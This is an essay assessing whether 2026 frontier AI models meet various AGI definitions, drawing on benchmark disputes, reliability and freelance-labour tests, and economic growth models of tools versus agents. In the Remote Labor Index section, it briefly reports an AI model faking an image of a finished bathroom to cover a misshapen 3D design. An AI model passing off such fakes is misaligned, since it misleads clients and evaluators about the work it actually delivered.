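OpenAI classes Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Business Standard, a model at that level can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems, largely without help. Experts who tested Astra without its safeguards found that it could break into hardened web browsers. The classification is OpenAI's judgement of how dangerous the model is and doesn't compare it with the best human hackers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a later specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Professional security teams had been examining Firefox for two decades, so finding that many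 is stronger evidence of superhuman skill than any ExploitBench score.

Small differences between models' scores deserve little weight. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* lists several figures that OpenAI changed after publication. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, for example, went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83, though the model stayed the same.

### Model or harness?

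Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model. The test scores efficiency, so a model that needs many more moves than people do to finish a level gets less credit for it. People have solved every game in the test, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

The dispute began in July, when Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's engineers reviewed the records of its play and reported their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn while seeing a shrinking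 share of it.

The engineers then changed two settings. They let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old material, they had the model summarise it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes company-specific settings from official scoring to keep comparisons fair.

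ARC Prize tested Astra with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, and with OpenAI's two settings. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, with OpenAI's settings. The settings affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With extra reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent under OpenAI's settings, compared with 62.7 percent at maximum reasoning under the standard harness. Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra.

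Whether 99.9 percent counts as the model's own achievement depends on what the harness contributed. Giving a model Stockfish adds skill it lacks, but OpenAI's settings add no knowledge of the games. They let Astra keep what it has worked out, as the human players could, so the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize's standard harness is still better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

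Other harnesses contribute more. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game, including a program for finding routes through a maze. The human testers had no such help. Nvidia built a harness that took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 percent to clearing every level, The Next Web reports. The combined score of model and harness is the relevant one for a buyer who wants to know what a system can accomplish. But a high score from a tailored harness is weak evidence that the model would perform well in a setting where nobody had built one.

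Under OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. But it stresses that the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most work outside a test.

### Reliability and complete jobs

METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon. The 50 percent horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most work requires a higher success rate, so METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, which is several times shorter. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, and its odds of success fall by 45 percent each time the task doubles in length. An 80 percent success rate means odds of four to one, which the model reaches only on tasks about a fifth as long, so its 80 percent horizon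 is about two hours.

In May 2026, METR already considered time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the benchmark horizons mislead even where METR can measure them. He compares them with records of how OpenAI's staff use its models. Between June and October 2026, the 80 percent horizon on that real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the gap to testers picking tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. This is plausible, but people also give a model harder work as it improves, which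 would hold down the success rate in OpenAI's records even if the model were getting much better.

GPT-6.2 Astra does not answer consistently. On a test of financial questions about real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91 percent, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. Because questions differ in difficulty, the true figure is between 62.5 and 91 percent. The model failed at least once on more than a third of the questions, so a user who needs the right answer every time can't rely on it for those.

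The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete paid projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 jobs that freelancers had done for clients, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The jobs took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

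*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test of how often AI systems match a professional on freelance projects. The best system at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects, and by July 2026 the record was 15.8 percent. *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) gives the ranking of November 10, with Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent. Fable 5.2 was released two months after the model at the centre of the AGI dispute, which matched the professional on about one project in five.

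This is probably the best available evidence about whole jobs, but the test favours the systems in some ways. The projects involve no conversation with the client and no physical work, and none lasts for months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each system gets up to 24 hours and is paired with a second AI that criticises drafts. Human judges score the results, which matters because an automated judge was much more lenient. It passed 17.9 percent of the projects by GPT-5.5, an older model, while humans passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, although the underlying three-dimensional model was misshapen.

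The July results also raise a problem for time horizons, because the systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a trained musician, but took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon is a useful summary only where longer tasks are harder for the machine, as they are in programming. Across remote work in general, the kind of task matters more than how long it takes a person.

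Mollick's trials with Fable 5.2 show some of what still goes wrong. He asked for an original research paper and got a clever study of what happens to company registrations when governments change the filing fee. It ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. The model also skipped the public registration of its plan, which Mollick had requested. He thinks simple errors are no longer the main weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

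### Do abilities rise together?

If one underlying ability drives most of a model's skills, a company that sets out to build a model that is superhuman at hacking will end up with one that is also good at law and accounting. If skills are largely separate, the company could build a model that is superhuman at hacking but not good at the other two.

Epoch's Capabilities Index treats ability as a single quantity. It combines many tests by giving each model one capability level C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and it assumes that

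expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The expected score rises with the gap between capability and difficulty, along the same curve that converts a lead in chess rating into an expected result. The formula produces a capability score, C, for every model whether or not a common ability exists, so the index can't prove that one does. The evidence for a common ability is that models that do better on one test tend to do better on others.

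OpenAI's table fits that pattern. Astra beats Sol on all of the more than 30 capability measures for which both have scores, from chemistry to reading sheet music. But OpenAI chose the measures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The firm's overall index gave both models 61. In December, thezvi reached a similar verdict in *AI #197*, judging GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

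Even if a strong common factor underlies a model's abilities, the model can be much better at some skills than others. Suppose three successive models score 80, 85 and 90 on mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 on architectural drawing. The two scores rise together, but the latest model is still excellent at mathematics and poor at drawing. The Capabilities Index tracks the rise but not the gap between the skills. That gap explains how the two models that top the index could both fail Hong's test of ordinary work.

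Some of the apparent unevenness in ability comes from the tests. Sol scored 83.0 percent on FrontierMath to Opus 5's 73.2, but 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to Opus 5's 30.2. Much of that contrast may come from the test harness, because changing two settings tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

Robotics provides the most surprising evidence of skill spreading from one area to another. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems built specifically for robots, and that its skill extends to tasks it was not trained on. thezvi quotes the claim in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, but nobody independent seems to have confirmed it. If the claim holds up, general-purpose models are overtaking narrow ones in a field far from text, although they remain far behind in chess. On the present evidence, a developer that improves a model in one area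 should expect gains of very different sizes in most other areas, and losses in some.

### Which definitions these systems meet

| Definition | Verdict on the strongest systems | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI, Morris and colleagues | Met | Chatbots already qualified in 2023 |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Undecided | No broad test against skilled adults |
| Ten areas, Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably missed | Learning that ends with the session |
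| OpenAI's charter | Missed so far | Most complete projects still below professional standard |
| METR's working definition | Missed | The same, and it includes projects lasting months |
| Learning efficiency, ARC Prize | Met within ARC-AGI-3, undecided elsewhere | Fewer actions than the median human |
| Full AGI, Aguirre | Missed | Far from top experts on many tasks |

Competent AGI, which requires matching the median skilled adult, is the most borderline case. If a system matched the typical professional on some kind of project, judges should prefer its work or call it a tie at least half the time. Fable 5.2 reaches 41.3 percent overall, but results vary widely by type of project. AI systems do well at audio work, logos and reports, and badly at buildings that must look right from every side. They also do better on short tasks than on whole projects, so Fable 5.2 would probably meet the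 threshold on a list made up mostly of short tasks and fall just below it on a list of whole projects.

EconoTimes (2026) treats it as an open question whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, because OpenAI published no result for it on GDPval, the company's own test of workplace tasks. The Remote Labor Index result of 20.8 percent clearly suggests that it does not, though that may soon change. The Center for AI Safety says that the best score on the index doubles every three months, and one more doubling from 41.3 percent would bring it well past half. Even that score would not meet the charter's definition, because the index leaves out physical work and work that depends on dealing with other people, which together make up much of the world's paid work.

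## Economic models of automating some tasks but not others

The best general-purpose models do some paid work very well and some badly. Economists have long modelled this kind of partial automation, because earlier machines also took over some tasks and left the rest to people. In most of their models, perfecting one task adds little to a country's output. The gain depends on the task's share of total costs and on how well more of that task can make up for less of the others.

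### Weak links and rising costs

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after cold weather made rubber seals called O-rings brittle enough to leak. The accident helped inspire a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces economists' formal work on weak links to that model.

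Kremer multiplies the quality of all the steps together, so one bad step reduces the value of the good ones. Suppose a product takes ten steps and workers get each one right 90 percent of the time. All ten go right only about 35 percent of the time. A machine that never fails at one of the steps raises this to 39 percent, and the remaining failures all come from the other nine steps. The machine would be worth more if workers did those steps better. If they got each of the nine right 99 percent of the time, the same machine would raise the success rate from 82 to 91 percent.

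In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) adds that weak links may speed up the harm from AI even as they slow the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one.

In the 1960s, William Baumol described what happens when productivity rises in some kinds of work but not others. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more goods. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Meanwhile, the improved product takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, unless people buy a great deal more of it. As that share shrinks, further improvement affects less of the economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) lists several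 growth models with this feature, including some in which AI also automates research.

### What the elasticity of substitution does

Whether people buy a great deal more of the cheap thing depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Economists build it into a production function, a formula that converts the quantity of each task into total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version of the standard one:

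Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the quantity of task i, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. If a machine then supplies one task in unlimited quantity, the term for that task falls to zero, but the terms for the other tasks don't change, and they limit total output.

Take an economy of 100 equally paid workers, of whom 20 do design and 80 do everything else. Design is then 20 percent of costs. Set both quantities to one at the start. When σ is 1/2, the formula becomes

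Y = 1 / (0.2/Y₁ + 0.8/Y₂).

Suppose a machine makes design ten times more productive and nobody changes jobs. Output rises to 1/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 1.22, a gain of 22 percent. If the machine makes design infinitely productive, output rises to 1/0.8, or 1.25, a gain of 25 percent, which is only three percentage points more.

If designers became ten times as productive, firms would do best to keep about 7 of the 20 and move the other 13 to other work, which would raise total output by 34 percent. If design became infinitely productive, all 20 could move, the other work would grow by a quarter, and total output would grow by 56 percent. So a large part of the benefit arrives only after people have changed jobs, which can take years.

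When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, tasks can easily replace one another. Even if no workers change tasks, a tenfold improvement in design raises output by about 105 percent and a hundredfold improvement raises it by 684 percent, with no upper limit as design improves further. If workers can move, they go into design rather than out of it, because buyers accept cheap design in place of almost everything else.

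| σ | Ten times better, nobody moves | Infinitely better, nobody moves | Ten times better, workers move | Infinitely better, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% | 28% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| 1 | 58% | No limit | 58% | No limit |
| 2 | 105% | No limit | 180% | No limit |

The elasticity σ matters far more for the leaps people associate with superhuman AI than for ordinary improvements. If design gets 10 percent better and no workers switch tasks, output rises by about 2 percent whether σ is 1/2 or 2.

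Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They can't observe it directly, so they rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as an upper limit on σ, because firms replace labour with capital partly by automating new tasks, which σ excludes. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) prefer 0.5 but acknowledge that some estimates are above one. Most of the evidence therefore favours a ceiling on the gains from automating only some tasks, but the table shows how much larger the gains could be without one.

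### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti apply the model to American history, using official figures on output, labour and capital for the whole private business sector (1950 to 2023), agriculture (1950 to 2021) and four industries (1987 to 2017). In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti need to assume that, on average, the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the typical task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that long calculations are hard for people and easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines. Firms would then first automate the tasks at which people are slow and therefore costly. The assumption is plausible, and they say that future work could test it.

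They also needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no agency tracks. To estimate it, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

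With those numbers, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For private business this comes to 1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, in percent a year. The baseline of −0.1, which includes people's own improvement at each task, contributes almost nothing. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950. Nearly all the growth comes from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

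In this model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves no money. The firm gains afterwards because the machine keeps improving in a way the worker would not have.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving at the historical rate. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that further cost reductions would hardly have mattered.

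Nearly all the machines behind that growth were narrow. A combine harvester, for example, can't weld. On these figures, narrow automation was enough to produce most of the productivity growth of the past 70 years, but it took a long succession of machines built for different work, because no single machine could have produced that growth, however good it became.

The mechanism is more convincing than the 87 percent estimate, which is sensitive to the model's assumptions. With σ at 0.1, the estimate falls to 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, it rises to 134 percent, which means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. Halving the automation rate, which ChatGPT supplied, has a larger effect. It cuts the machines' lead over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti then report no share of lost growth. A February summary of their work, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation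 and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution at "around half", and they mark the March version as preliminary.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also run the model forward from 2020 in two simulations. In both, ideas now make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In one, AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, while in the other every industry improves as fast as computer manufacturing did after 1987.

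| | AI continues the past | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The model predicts infinite income, which is impossible in the real world, because nothing in the model stops growth once machines can do every task. The slow version also reaches infinite income if machines eventually do every task, but for the first 75 years its path is almost identical whether or not that ever happens. People living through those years would see growth rise slightly and would have no way to tell which outcome was coming.

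If a few percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines did 95 percent of tasks infinitely well but could never do the other 5 percent, output would rise to about 3.6 times its old level, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. After that, output would depend on the people doing the remaining 5 percent.

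The fast version calls for some caution because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, roughly double the usual US rate. It describes what would happen if the whole economy resembled the computer industry, which it didn't in 2020 and doesn't now. Jones and Tonetti call the two versions extremes and expect something in between. In newer runs, which Jones presented in May, growth is somewhat faster, reaching 13 percent by 2040 in the fast version.

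### What free software would be worth

Coding is one of the skills at which current AI is strongest, so software is a natural test. At the same talk in May, Jones estimated that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer. The calculation uses this formula, where s is the share of the economy that machines perfect:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

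Software is about 2 percent of American output. The gain in output equals that share only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the value behind Jones's figure. The gain is 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, and 6 percent if σ is 0.75.

The formula also assumes that every other input stays where it is. If the people and equipment now making software moved to other work, as the designers did in the example above, the gain at σ = 1/2 would be about 4 percent. The 2 percent share may also be too low, because Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industries, which include software companies but not the programmers who work at banks and carmakers. Even tripling the share would give a one-time gain of about 6 percent.

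Output rises more when AI takes over a larger share of the work than when it gets better at the work it already does. In the March paper, Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive labour earns a third of national income and that AI does all of it infinitely well. Output rises by 18 percent if σ is 0.3, by 50 percent if σ is 1/2, and to 3.4 times its old level if σ is 3/4. Jones's essay this summer includes a similar calculation in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. The share is larger than in the March paper but the gain is close to the 18 percent there, which is what the formula gives if σ is 0.2.

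### Why forecasts for the next decade differ sevenfold

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with an estimate of 0.7 points. Over a decade, productivity would rise by less than 1 percent on Acemoglu's estimate and by about 7 percent on theirs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel reached the larger figure by questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, so the dispute is over the inputs to the calculation.

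Korinek and colleagues set out the kind of calculation that Acemoglu popularised:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks that AI affects × how often people use AI on those tasks × saving each time

The formula omits the elasticity σ because it is an approximation for fairly small savings, where σ hardly matters. The four inputs are multiplied together, so modest disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the total. The middle row of the table is Korinek and colleagues' "substantial change" scenario for the start of 2030. The other two rows are illustrations, with inputs chosen to give ten-year totals close to the two estimates.

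| | Labour's share | Tasks affected | Use on those tasks | Saving (log points) | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total near Acemoglu's | 0.6 | 20% | 25% | 0.30 | 0.9% |
| Substantial change, 2030 | 0.6 | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| Total near Aghion and Bunel's | 0.6 | 45% | 50% | 0.52 | 7.0% |

A saving of 0.45 log points means costs fall by about 36 percent. Each input in the last row is at most two and a quarter times its counterpart in the first, but the total is almost eight times as large. A superhuman skill mainly raises the last input, the saving each time it is used. This adds little to the total if the skill applies to few tasks or few firms use it.

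Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate close to their "modest change" scenario, in which output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. They place Aghion and Bunel's estimate close to their "substantial change" scenario, in which output is 8.3 percent higher. Output rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in more equipment. In a third scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

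Jones is a co-author, and σ is still only 0.5 in all three scenarios. Someone who believes in weak links can therefore still expect fast growth, but only if AI spreads across a great deal of work. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, and it comes from a research institute at Anthropic, which sells AI.

### Would the elasticity stay the same?

Every estimate of σ comes from an economy in which people did most of the thinking. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that numbers fitted to the past 40 years will still hold after the progress of the past three to five. *AI and Scale* (2026) gives some reason to think that an elasticity measured at one stage of automation needn't hold at the next. In its model of computer vision, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation spreads. However, this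 elasticity differs from σ, and it moves towards weak links rather than away from them.

Jones replies that the history of computing already provides a test. A desktop machine today has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent an ever larger share of their income on it as it got cheaper. The share going to computers did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent, as a σ below one predicts.

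The evidence is good for computers so far. But Jones explains that the weak link is deciding which matrix to invert, which a person has to do, while a computer does the inversion almost instantly. An AI that could make that decision would remove the weak link, so the computer precedent applies well to a narrow system such as AlphaFold and less well to a system with the breadth of human ability.

The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. The author expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines can do everything, but they expect this to take longer. They think people will still be needed for several decades to rewire a renovated building, run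 a kindergarten class or care for a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to overtake people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires. Progress in robotics over the next few years will be better evidence of who is right than another estimate of σ.

### Can firms design around the weak links?

Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti assume new ideas are spread evenly across all tasks, although inventors have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding production back. Farboodi, Koh and Xia model a similar effect in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where, if tasks are poor substitutes, capital flows towards the tasks for which firms have the least data and automation keeps spreading. Coey adds that people and AI often do a task together, so better AI could make human labour more productive on the tasks that remain bottlenecks.

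Jones and Tonetti allow for redesign by defining a task broadly and counting each new way of doing it as an improvement in the same task. Tilling the soil, for example, remains one task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a tractor steered by satellite. The historical automation rate therefore already includes much redesign, as well as inventors' past efforts to address bottlenecks. Korinek and colleagues find that the first estimate of the TFP gain is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, as long as the cost of the task falls by the same amount. However, the division of the gain between workers and owners of capital does depend on whether AI helps or replaces workers.

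This answers the objection that the models ignore redesign, but it doesn't show that redesign will continue at its past pace. Inventors always wanted to fix bottlenecks but often couldn't. If AI makes that easier, machines could take over more than 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The fast simulation, which uses a rate of about 4 percent, shows how much difference a higher rate makes.

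### What about new goods?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, and they told ChatGPT that every task had to have existed in 1950. Much of what people buy today did not exist then. A model in which technology only makes old things cheaper would understate the effect of a technology that mainly creates new things.

They first answer that new tasks don't automatically help. If every task is essential, adding one means production can fail in one more way, and output can fall. This argument fits new steps in making an old product, such as repairing the office computer, but it fits new products poorly because buyers can ignore a product they don't want. Their second answer is better. They tried a version of the model in which firms invent new varieties of goods, and it gave many of the same predictions, though the mathematics was considerably more complicated. They leave the full version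 to future research, so how much new goods would add is still unknown.

Some of the new goods may also be worth far more than they add to measured output. Conversable Economist gives the example of medical research, where AI might help give people now alive several more decades of good health. A single narrow system that contributed to a cure could greatly improve human welfare while barely raising the growth rate.

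## Economic models of narrow tools against general agents

The models above measure how many tasks machines can do, but not whether a person directs the machine at each step. Human direction matters to people who want AI to remain a set of tools, because they believe tools can deliver most of the benefits with much less danger. Their opponents think a country that limited itself to tools would give up most of the possible growth.

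### The case for tools and the case for agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes both sides of the debate over narrow tools and general agents before quantifying the difference. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that controllable tools can transform health care, climate policy and development without the existential risks of unbounded AGI. Aguirre also wants developers to build tools and stop short of full AGI. Marcus prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold to a race for general ones, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has proposed superintelligence confined to particular fields, such as medicine. Their economic case is strongest if much of AI's value lies in solving a modest number of hard problems, since a system that designs a cancer drug doesn't also need to run the drug company.

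Gwern, an independent writer on AI, argues that agents outperform tools at many tasks and are more economically efficient. With a tool, nothing happens until someone reads its output and decides what to do. A firm whose software can act at once will often have lower costs than a rival that pays someone to approve each step, so competition pushes firms towards agents even if they would rather keep people in charge. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, raised a different objection in 2025. They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from research and development.

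Gwern's argument is about autonomy, while Erdil and Barnett's is about breadth. A warehouse robot that works unsupervised has autonomy but very little breadth, so one argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Sytsma's two worlds

Sytsma compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI never replaces a worker. In Agent World, it can replace any worker, and firms can run as many copies as they can afford. Sytsma uses Agent World to represent AGI and Tool World to represent a collection of narrow systems. With total output written as Y, the production functions are

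Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent equals. If firms ran one agent per worker and each agent equalled one worker, output would rise by 57 percent before capital or technology changed.

Research raises A, and each improvement takes more effort than the last. In Tool World, AI makes every human researcher somewhat more productive, while in Agent World, agents do research themselves.

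Firms get agents by buying computing power, which Sytsma measures in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. The range for one agent runs from about 100 petaflop-days to 100,000. The low end is close to the 87 or so petaflop-days that a human brain would perform in a working year of 2,087 hours, according to one estimate of the brain's speed. The high end represents AI about a thousand times less efficient than a brain.

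In Sytsma's model, the price of computing falls by 15 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2025. At some point between 2026 and 2030, agents also begin to help create more agents. Sytsma represents this feedback by letting each unit of computing run more agents as computing gets cheaper. A dollar runs about 36 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025 with the weakest feedback, and about 665 times as many with the strongest.

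| Input | Range | Sytsma's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP invested in computing | 0.3% to 10% | Limited |
| Boost from tools to each human researcher | 10% to 90% | Limited |
| Agents per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Workers each agent equals | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Human researchers each research agent equals | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
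| Strength of self-replication | 0.1 to 1.0 | Pure speculation |

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran both worlds 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

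Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. In Sytsma's detailed results, its output in 2045 averages 3.55 times Tool World's and 3.68 times the output with no AI. Elsewhere, Sytsma describes its economy as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's, but "three" and "nearly four" are loose roundings.

Even 3.55 overstates the typical result, because a few runs with explosive growth raise the average. At the median growth rates of 4.6 and 2.0 percent, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. The gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing can run, and nobody has direct evidence about that number.

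Tool World comes out ahead in about 2 percent of runs, by an average of 0.1 points a year. This happens when agents are inefficient and computing is scarce. It may also reflect Sytsma's research equations, in which tools boost human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World. A real country with weak agents could keep using tools as well.

Sytsma also reports that growth barely improves while agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but is far higher when they make up at least 90 percent. In different places, Sytsma puts the advantage by 2045 at more than 15, at least 25 or more than 30 percentage points. Sytsma explains that ideas keep getting harder to find, and only a huge research workforce can overcome this. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

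Much of this threshold comes from counting agents as a share of researchers. At 10 percent there is one agent for every nine people, at 50 percent one per person, and at 90 percent nine per person. If an agent equals one person, going from 10 to 50 percent raises the total research workforce by 80 percent, while going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by five. The top group also has no upper limit on the number of agents per person. The simulations show that vast numbers of agents produce vast growth, but they give little reason to think that 90 percent is a special point.

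Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, so the gap measures what a country would lose economically by choosing tools. To offset that loss, Tool World's extra safety would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how risk-averse the country is. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Tegmark could accept these figures and still prefer tools, since the catastrophe he fears would do far more damage.

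### Narrow systems that act alone

Agent World's lead is partly built into the model. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, because population growth limits Tool World by definition. Tools in the model also help only researchers, and each run fixes their boost for all 20 years. The model therefore leaves out any gains from software that makes accountants more productive, or from successors to research tools such as AlphaFold. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, attribute most productivity growth since 1950 to the automation of new tasks, nearly all of it by narrow machines. Tool World's extra 0.2 points a year is therefore a poor guide to how much narrow AI could achieve.

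AI in Tool World is narrow and supervised, while AI in Agent World is general and autonomous, so comparing the two worlds can't show which difference produces the growth. The comparison also leaves out AI that is general but supervised, which would soon run short of supervisors. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, people can get through at most ten times as much work, however many systems they have.

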